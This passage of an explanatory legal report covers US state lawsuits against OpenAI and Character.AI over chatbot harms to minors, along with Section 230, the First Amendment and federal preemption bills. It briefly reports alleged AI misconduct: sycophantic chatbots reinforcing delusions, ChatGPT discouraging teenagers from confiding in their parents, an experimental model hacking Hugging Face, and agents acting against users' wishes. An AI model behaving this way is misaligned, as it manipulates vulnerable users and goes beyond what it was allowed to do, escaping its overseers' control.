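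Kentucky considers the restriction inadequate. According to its complaint, children can get around it with a false birthdate and can still use a newer feature called Stories to set up romantic or violent scenes between chatbots. Both criticisms are plausible, but ending open-ended chat for minors goes further than anything the December letter asked for, and it means giving up some of the company's most devoted users.

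The same week Kentucky sued, news came that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle families' lawsuits from several states. These included the Setzer case and one in which a chatbot allegedly suggested that killing one's parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Google was a defendant because Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology there. It had also rehired them in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that licensed some of Character.AI's technology. The companies did not disclose the settlement terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The families' settlements don't stop Kentucky or any other state from suing over the same conduct.

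### Florida sues OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of personally pushing the release of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without enough safety review.

The complaint has ten counts. Four come under Florida's consumer protection law, and the rest include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Much of the case rests on OpenAI's advertising. The company has told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida argues that this is false because ChatGPT can lead teenagers to self-harm, addiction and a decline in thinking skills. The state also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person pronouns and emotional language, which it says falsely present the software as having human characteristics.

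Florida mainly asks the court to make OpenAI stop understating ChatGPT's risks and to bar it from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting their consent. The second request repeats the rules in COPPA, the federal law on children's data. But Florida says it is not suing under that law. It cites the alleged COPPA violations only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law. Avoiding federal claims probably makes it easier to keep the case in Florida state court.

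The state also wants damages and up to $10,000 per willful violation. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes a separate, ongoing criminal investigation, which state prosecutors opened after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people.

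### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the complaints and found long identical passages. The states coordinated the filings and share lawyers.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI sold a harmful product after promising safety. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. According to the suits, ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan violent attacks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told it. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent,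 much as they had accused Meta.

The suits seek changes to ChatGPT, stronger protection for users, civil penalties and damages. Some of the states want more. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports requests to restrict work on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) adds limits on testing advanced models and the deletion of user data. The research limits have little to do with teenagers' mental health and fit better with the complaints' passages about AI agents that act against their users' wishes or commit computer crimes. Iowa brings a separate count on that subject. A county judge may be reluctant to supervise AI research, so the states may be asking for these limits partly to have something to concede in negotiations.

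The maximum penalty is much higher in some states than in others. Suppose a company misled 20,000 children's parents in each state and committed one willful violation per child. At Kentucky's rate it would owe up to

20,000 × $2,000 = $40 million.

At Florida's $10,000 per violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, and at $50,000, the highest figure in the October suits, it would be $1 billion. The total would depend heavily on how the jury counted violations, as in New Mexico's case against Meta.

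Iowa seems to have been preparing its case for months. In April it asked for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) explains that the claims would be new, complex and expensive to pursue. The firm would work for a contingency fee, and the office had decided that competitive bidding was "not feasible". Critics of the tobacco cases also objected to contingency fees combined with a lack of competitive bidding. It isn't clear whether this is the firm that all eight states share.

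In August Iowa also led 15 states in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI about an experimental model that had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Six of the eight October plaintiffs had joined that letter. The signatures on the two 2025 letters about chatbots were a poor guide to who would sue, since Kansas had signed neither.

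Suing separately is less efficient than suing jointly. Courts in nine states, including Florida, will consider many of the same claims, and OpenAI will have to defend itself in all of them. One court's ruling won't bind the others, so a single early win would not protect the company, but a single large loss could raise the price of settling everywhere else.

### A mostly Republican group, so far

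Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, and Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that this makes the issue look partisan, and that the group is much smaller than the one that sued Meta in 2023. Including the suits by Kentucky and Florida, Republicans brought nine of the first ten state chatbot suits.

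Many Democratic attorneys general also signed the 2025 letters, and Oregon's sued OpenAI over child safety on November 17, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. The tobacco suits also started with one party, in that case the Democrats, and then spread to the other. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, concerns autonomous AI agents, not psychological harm.

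### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Its safeguards include parental controls, break reminders, and model settings meant to reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter limits and more parental controls. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and anyone under 18 is supposed to have a parent's permission.

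The company also argues that most teenagers use ChatGPT sensibly. It told the Associated Press that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, has the figures). This is a useful reply to the idea that ChatGPT has addicted a generation. But an average can hide a small group of very heavy users. If 99% of teenagers used it for 10 minutes a day and 1% used it for eight hours, the average would be

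0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 480 = 14.7 minutes.

The states' worst cases would be in that 1%. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it, so the figure on learning doesn't rule out emotional dependence.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta made the same argument when it settled. OpenAI has a point, since almost all the suits are against OpenAI even though the December letter went to more than a dozen companies. According to the October complaints, ChatGPT has nearly half of the US chatbot market, so a settlement with OpenAI alone would come close to a national standard but leave out the rest of the market.

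### The charity-law route

Delaware and California had a different kind of power over OpenAI because it began in 2015 as a charity, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to stop one from giving up assets meant for its charitable purpose. They don't have to show that the charity deceived or injured anyone.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring to attract more investment. According to Florida, the plan would have lifted the caps on investors' profits and ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Japanese investor SoftBank then put up $40 billion, half of it on the condition that OpenAI lift the profit cap by early 2026. A long court fight with either state could therefore have put $20 billion at risk, which gave the two attorneys general leverage before they filed anything.

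OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave its nonprofit in control after discussions with the offices of Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta. That September, Jennings and Bonta wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT and said its safeguards had not worked. In October they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's new structure, and the company made several commitments in return. The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's board, and the nonprofit's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI also promised California that it would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

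These commitments came before the December letter and before any state sued OpenAI. They mostly determine who makes safety decisions rather than what those decisions must be. The committee can halt a risky release but doesn't have to, and the agreements don't limit what ChatGPT may say to a teenager. The states that sued in October are skeptical of the arrangement. They list OpenAI's "largely abandoned" nonprofit status, in Bernard and Hendrix's words, among the things they say made the company look safer than it was.

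Other states can't easily copy this approach because it depends on a charity that needs an attorney general's cooperation, and Google, Meta and Character.AI were never charities.

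## What must the states prove, and what defences do AI companies have?

The states suing OpenAI and Character.AI make several kinds of legal claim that need different evidence. A deception claim depends mainly on what the company told the public. The others depend more on whether chatbots hurt people, which is much harder to prove.

| Claim | What a state generally has to show | Does it need proof of harm? |
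|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | No |
| Unfairness | A practice likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh | Likely harm is enough |
| Product liability | A defect in a product that caused an injury | Yes, usually to a particular person |
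| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, which the company helped cause | Yes, to the community |

The exact tests vary by state, though many state courts borrow the Federal Trade Commission's definitions of deception and unfairness.

### Winning without proving a death

Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot won't discuss suicide methods with teenagers, but its own tests show that it does in one in twenty such conversations. Most parents would want to know that before letting a child use it. A state could win penalties for the false statement even if no teenager was harmed.

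A family suing over a death must show more than a state does. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Sewell Setzer's mother sued over his death, partly under Florida's consumer protection law, and had to allege that deception had caused an actual loss. Florida's attorney general can seek penalties under the same law without showing that the deception harmed a particular person.

In a part of the case against OpenAI unrelated to suicide, the Florida Attorney General objects to ads that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage people's health care but don't mention that it can be wrong. The complaint cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events.

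OpenAI can reply that it warns users about mistakes. Such warnings helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025, after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a Georgia court found that, given the disclaimers, no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact. That argument would be awkward to reuse in Florida because Sam Altman promoted ChatGPT as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket," which encourages people to trust its answers.

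Courts usually treat vague boasts as harmless sales talk, so the wording of each claim will matter. "Industry-leading" is probably too vague to be false, while "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is closer to a factual claim, although the word "helps" makes it easier for OpenAI to defend. In the states' case against Meta, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to hear arguments on a key motion in April 2026 because neither side had identified the specific statements at issue, according to Daily Journal's *Meta summary judgment motions halted over missing statements* (2026).

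Some statements in the OpenAI suits are easier to check. Bernard and Hendrix mention a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which OpenAI allegedly did not keep. The company's records should show whether it did. A state can also sue over what a company left out. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children that the bots were real, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers who defend companies in such cases.

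A large drawback of deception claims for the states is that a company can stop deceiving people by changing its advertising, without changing the chatbot. A state has a stronger case for changes to the product if it can also show that the product is harmful.

### What the research shows about harm

The largest early trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. It randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

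People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, the finding that attracted the most attention. But the researchers assigned the type of conversation, not the amount, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one. And it included no teenagers, who are the focus of the states' cases.

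Experiments on sycophancy give better evidence of cause and effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, which supports the states' argument that companies have a commercial reason to build agreeable chatbots. But the effects measured in these experiments are much milder than losing touch with reality.

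Two studies from 2026 looked for more serious effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They judged that about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such conversations. But they could see only the conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what users came to believe or did next.

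Søren Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They found several dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number could be higher. The researchers also can't be sure that these patients would have stayed well without a chatbot.

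OpenAI has published figures from its own service. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so the figures imply

800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 and 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million

people a week. These are large numbers, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this popular will hear from many of them.

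Another figure in the same announcement may be more useful to the states. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. A state could compare the failure rates, 9% and 23%, with what OpenAI was telling parents at the time.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Chatbots can also improve people's mental health. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among depressed participants who used it, a much larger drop than among those on the waiting list. But clinical researchers designed Therabot for treatment and staff monitored its messages,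 so a general chatbot may not work as well.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not Daniel De Freitas, whom Kentucky is suing) and several colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. That study measured immediate relief, whereas the MIT trial followed people for a month. A chatbot could relieve someone's loneliness in the short term and still leave them with fewer friends a year later.

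These benefits matter legally because courts usually weigh them against the harm in an unfairness claim. OpenAI could argue that many of the million people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week would otherwise have told nobody. The states would have a stronger case against a particular feature, such as flattery, than against chatbots in general, because a company would struggle to show that users benefit from being told they're right when they're wrong.

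### How this compares with smoking

The states had much stronger scientific evidence against the tobacco companies. By 1964, the US Surgeon General had concluded that an average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely as a nonsmoker to get lung cancer, and that the risk rose with heavier smoking. By the time Mississippi sued, researchers had followed some smokers for forty years.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody has followed its users for even five years. Loneliness and suicidal thinking are also common among people who have never used a chatbot, while lung cancer is rare among people who have never smoked. Cigarettes changed little between 1984 and 1994, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Even a careful study of a 2024 model may describe a product that no longer exists when a jury hears about it.

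AI companies hold some of the best evidence. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, which created a natural experiment. The company could compare how often signs of delusion appeared in conversations before, during and after the update. Outside researchers can't do this without the chat logs, but attorneys general can demand internal studies during an investigation. The tobacco documents mattered because they showed what the companies knew. AI companies' records could show this too, and could also help to establish whether the harm is real.

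Current evidence fits a claim that some chatbot designs are likely to hurt some vulnerable users. It is much too weak to show how many deaths chatbots have caused or whether they do more harm than good overall. That makes a broad public nuisance claim difficult, even if a court accepts that nuisance law covers products, a question that divided judges in the opioid cases.

### Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

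Section 230 shields a service from liability for other people's content, but not for content the service is even partly responsible for creating. A user who posts a suicide method on Facebook is its author, but if ChatGPT writes one, the most natural reading is that OpenAI's software created it.

A company might argue that it only rearranges what others supplied, because a model learns from text written by other people and responds to a user's request. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, defends this position by citing rulings that protected websites when their algorithms recommended users' content. But recommending a post leaves its words unchanged, while a chatbot usually writes new sentences. A company's case would be stronger if its chatbot had quoted a website accurately or if a user had tricked it into producing something illegal. Eric Goldman, a law professor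 at Santa Clara University, suggested in *Reason* that the law might treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators."

Early rulings favor plaintiffs. In *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026, a federal court in California let a case proceed on the theory that Meta had helped create unlawful ads through its own AI tools. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter concluded that platforms may lose Section 230 protection for AI-written advertising if other courts agree. But the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

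OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 in the *Walters* case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* offers the plausible explanation that OpenAI could win on ordinary defamation law and so had no reason to risk a ruling that Section 230 didn't apply.

Section 230 has also become less useful to companies that want to avoid a trial. On August 10, 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal a Section 230 ruling before its trial with the states (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The judges treated the law as a defense against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses the argument early may therefore have to go through a full trial before it can appeal. Masnick and Beadon object in *section 230*, on the technology blog Techdirt, that the main point of the law was to get bad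 cases thrown out quickly. They're right that the cost of a trial can force a company to settle even when it would eventually win. Meta settled 16 days after the ruling, though it had many other reasons to settle.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment is probably the more serious obstacle for the states. Courts have repeatedly dismissed lawsuits that blamed films, music or games for a suicide or a murder. Character.AI relied on those cases when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*, as AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* describes. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots said.

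In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway said it had not explained how they were similar. A game's writers use characters and plot to communicate ideas, but she thought it unclear whether any person was expressing anything through the words an AI model strings together. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about using AI to moderate social media.

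FIRE, a free-speech group, calls this a "cursory analysis" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The group's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) stresses how widely people use AI to communicate and find information. The criticism has some merit. If AI output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor, and users would lose something valuable even if no human had chosen each word. But protected speech can still lead to liability, as with fraud, so Conway could let parts of the lawsuit continue without denying that chatbots produce speech.

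The ruling also decided less than either side sometimes suggests. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, Goldman highlighted the words "at this stage." The families settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Later chatbot rulings have mostly avoided the question:

- In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the Connecticut murder-suicide. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the decision turned on whether related state cases would resolve every claim.
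- In July a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google continue. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately biased its AI against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot itself. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left the new legal issues for later.
- OpenAI faces private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, one plaintiff argues that the First Amendment doesn't excuse the company's conduct.

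A deception claim avoids most of this problem because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising. A court can punish OpenAI for telling parents something false without deciding whether ChatGPT's own words are speech. But the problem returns if a state asks for an order controlling what ChatGPT says. For example, Florida objects to ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language, and a court that banned them would come close to editing conversations.

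Companies and states both need to take consistent positions on Section 230 and the First Amendment. If a chatbot's words count as the company's own under Section 230, the company can argue that they should also count as its own speech under the First Amendment. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* makes this argument in its second part. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company can create something without using it to express an idea. The states will have to defend roughly that position.

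### Product or service?

Product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and water heaters. The maker of a defective product can be liable for resulting injuries even if the maker was careful. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service," according to the National Law Review, and courts don't usually apply this strict rule to services. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google made a similar argument in a suit over a man's suicide, saying that a chatbot's changing outputs don't suit product liability.

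In *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check ages or its use of human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. This distinction matters less to the states than to families, because consumer protection laws generally cover services as well as goods.

A company can also argue that it wasn't responsible for what a user did. In a suit over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense is weaker when the chat logs contain many warnings. According to Kentucky's complaint, a minor mentioned suicidal intent to Character.AI more than fifty times, and the company did not alert her parents.

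### The line between design and content

Conway's distinction resembles one that courts have used in the social media cases. A state may be able to sue over the features Instagram built, even though it generally can't sue over users' posts. In an early ruling in the Meta case, Gonzalez Rogers allowed the states' unfairness claims but used Section 230 to limit which features they could cover.

In June 2026 she rejected Meta's request to end the states' case before trial. The Next Web's *Judge clears states to try claim that Meta hooked children* reports that she left the jury to decide whether Meta's apps were addictive, whether the company had falsely denied designing them that way, and whether it had aimed them partly at children. She also ruled that Meta had not met COPPA's notice and parental-consent requirements. Privacy claims can be useful to states because, as in this ruling, they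 can win them without proving that anyone was hurt.

The following month the judge let four states use evidence that Meta had made false statements about content moderation, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026). Section 230 protects many of a company's choices about which posts to remove, but it doesn't let the company lie about those choices.

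Other courts have ruled similarly. In June, a Los Angeles judge upheld a $6 million verdict for a woman who had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram, and rejected Google and Meta's Section 230 defense (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Massachusetts's highest court had already let the state's separate case against Meta continue. Goldman wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) that the decision severely limited, or perhaps eliminated, Section 230 in Massachusetts.

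Critics think the distinction is artificial. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) calls New Mexico's case a way around Section 230 that punishes platforms for their users' speech. They have a point, because a feed can't keep people scrolling for hours without posts. But two apps with the same posts can differ in whether they send notifications at 2 a.m., and a company can change when it sends notifications without removing any posts.

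The line between design and content is harder to draw for chatbots because the product is mostly words. Age checks, time limits, alerts to parents and a memory feature that is on by default are clearly design. A single reply telling a user that crazy people don't ask whether they're crazy looks like content. Sycophancy is both, because the company produces it through training but users encounter it only in what the chatbot says.

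As a rough rule, a state's claim is safer if the company could fix the problem without changing the chatbot's answers. The safest claims are therefore about age checks and warnings, while complaints about flattery and delusions are riskier. A court could still treat flattery as a design defect if the state showed that training had made the model agree with users regardless of the subject. An order to reduce that tendency wouldn't favor any particular opinion.

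### What the age-verification decision adds

In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The majority held that states can keep sexual material from children when it is obscene for them, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so. It considered the burden on adults of proving their age incidental, and applied a more lenient test than the one that had helped defeat Congress's 1998 law on online pornography.

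The decision should help a state that wants age checks for chatbots offering sexual role-play, the main subject of the attorneys general's August 2025 letter. It helps much less with ordinary conversation, because minors have a right to ask about history or discuss their feelings but no right to see the material that Texas restricted. A law that required everyone to prove their age before using ChatGPT would burden much lawful speech, and a court might apply a stricter test.

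California's law on social media feeds offers another way to defend age-based limits. It restricts addictive feeds and certain notifications for minors unless a parent consents. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while Google, Meta and TikTok challenge it. EPIC (2026), which had supported the state, said the ruling found that addictive features aren't protected speech. If appeals courts agree, states could try similar limits on chatbot features that keep teenagers talking, such as unprompted messages.

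### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI is now in bankruptcy. On October 14, 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for consumer protections in any sale of the company or its data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company holds users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships, and a buyer could reverse its voluntary limits on minors.

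Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws, but it limits the state's ability to collect money. Kentucky could win its case and recover little from the company. Kentucky's claims against the founders personally may now be worth more.

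## Will Congress adopt these demands or override the states?

By early December 2026, Congress had done neither. The House had passed a child-safety bill that includes parental controls for chatbots, and a Senate committee had approved a stricter package, but the chambers had not agreed on a text. No bill to block state AI laws had become law either. A federal law to protect children who use chatbots looks more likely than one that ends the states' lawsuits, though Congress could combine the two in one bill.

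### What preemption could remove

States can use two kinds of law against chatbot companies. Some laws apply only to AI, such as those requiring a chatbot to remind teenagers that it isn't human. Consumer protection laws apply to every business, and Kentucky and Florida are suing mainly under those. If Congress overrode only the AI laws, Florida could still argue that OpenAI's ads misled parents. If it overrode both kinds, Florida could lose its case without a ruling on that claim.

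The main proposals draw this line in different places. The table's second row comes from GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the third from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and the last from Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

| Proposal | What states could not do | What they could still do |
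|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, for ten years | Enforce general laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Regulate AI development, for three years | Regulate other subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Put new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Enforce general laws, protect minors, and regulate businesses that use AI |
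| KIDS Act, as passed by the House in June 2026 | Fall below the federal rules | Pass and enforce stricter laws |

As worded, the FRONTIER Act would probably not block the current lawsuits, which rest on general laws and mostly concern minors. But the three subjects it would bar states from regulating overlap with the attorneys general's December 2025 demands, which included published safety tests, outside audits and a public log of incidents. If a state wrote those demands into a law protecting adults, the Act might preempt it. However, a court could decide that the Act doesn't cover psychological harm, because the bill is mainly about catastrophic risks.

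A clause that preserves consumer protection law may also leave unclear what states can investigate. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a multistate investigation. She requested documents on advertising and health data, which are ordinary consumer subjects, and on sycophancy, which is about how the model behaves. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) points out that Congress could promise to protect consumer law and still define any investigation of a model's behavior as a forbidden AI rule.

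### From a 99–1 vote to an executive order

The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, after 40 attorneys general had written to Congress opposing it. Senate Republicans then tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, but abandoned it because she thought it would still leave children exposed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. It had more support than that vote suggests, since even Ted Cruz, its main Senate champion, voted to remove it once he had lost.

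Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach the language to the annual defense bill, but thirty-six attorneys general objected, and congressional leaders left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It told White House staff to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. The exemption suggests that the administration considered child-safety laws hard to attack politically, though the order did not bar the task force from challenging them.

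An executive order can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but it can't cancel the law. The main test so far came in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a 2024 law on AI discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one that mostly requires notices. The suits may have contributed to the change, although Colorado's legislators had already delayed the original law and were looking for ways to soften it. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the administration's approach among the things to watch for.

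### Trading preemption for child safety

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override some state AI laws but preserve the states' traditional powers over fraud, consumer protection and child protection. A 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act followed on June 4, combining its three-year freeze with twice-yearly audits of the leading AI developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

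A few days later, Axios reported that the White House was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act and other technology bills if Congress preempted some state AI laws. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 ban, led the talks. Child safety is popular and preemption isn't, so combining them could win votes that preemption wouldn't win alone. Combining them could also lose votes from both sides, as happened when sponsors of privacy bills traded preemption for private lawsuits. No agreement was public at the time of the report, and the House and Senate later moved their child-safety bills separately.

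In July, Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which took a narrower approach and had Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's tiered duties for large developers. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

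In September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a law establishing federal oversight of AI safety testing and a government-led response to AI incidents. They also insisted that the law not preempt state laws and let states enforce it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Kentucky, Florida and seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October did not sign. Their absence doesn't show that they favor preemption, because the letter also called for international cooperation to slow AI development, which many Republicans oppose.

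### The bills on children and chatbots

Three bills have received the most attention. The details given here about the GUARD Act and about enforcement of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) come from the versions senators introduced in 2025.

| Bill | Main requirements | Who would enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Age verification for chatbot users, no AI companions for minors, and regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human | The US attorney general and state attorneys general, with penalties of up to $100,000 | Does not appear to have become law |
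| KOSA | A duty of care, meaning reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression, on social media and gaming platforms | The FTC, with states enforcing most of the other duties | Approved by a Senate committee; no vote yet in the full Senate |
| KIDS Act | "Reasonable policies" against some harms to minors, and parental controls, including for chatbots | Federal and state officials | Passed by the House |

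The House passed the KIDS Act on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under the procedure it used. Democrats had agreed to support the bill after Republicans rewrote the preemption clause to allow stricter state laws. But Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had campaigned against Craigslist and MySpace as Connecticut's attorney general, called the revised bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). He and Blackburn want the duty of care.

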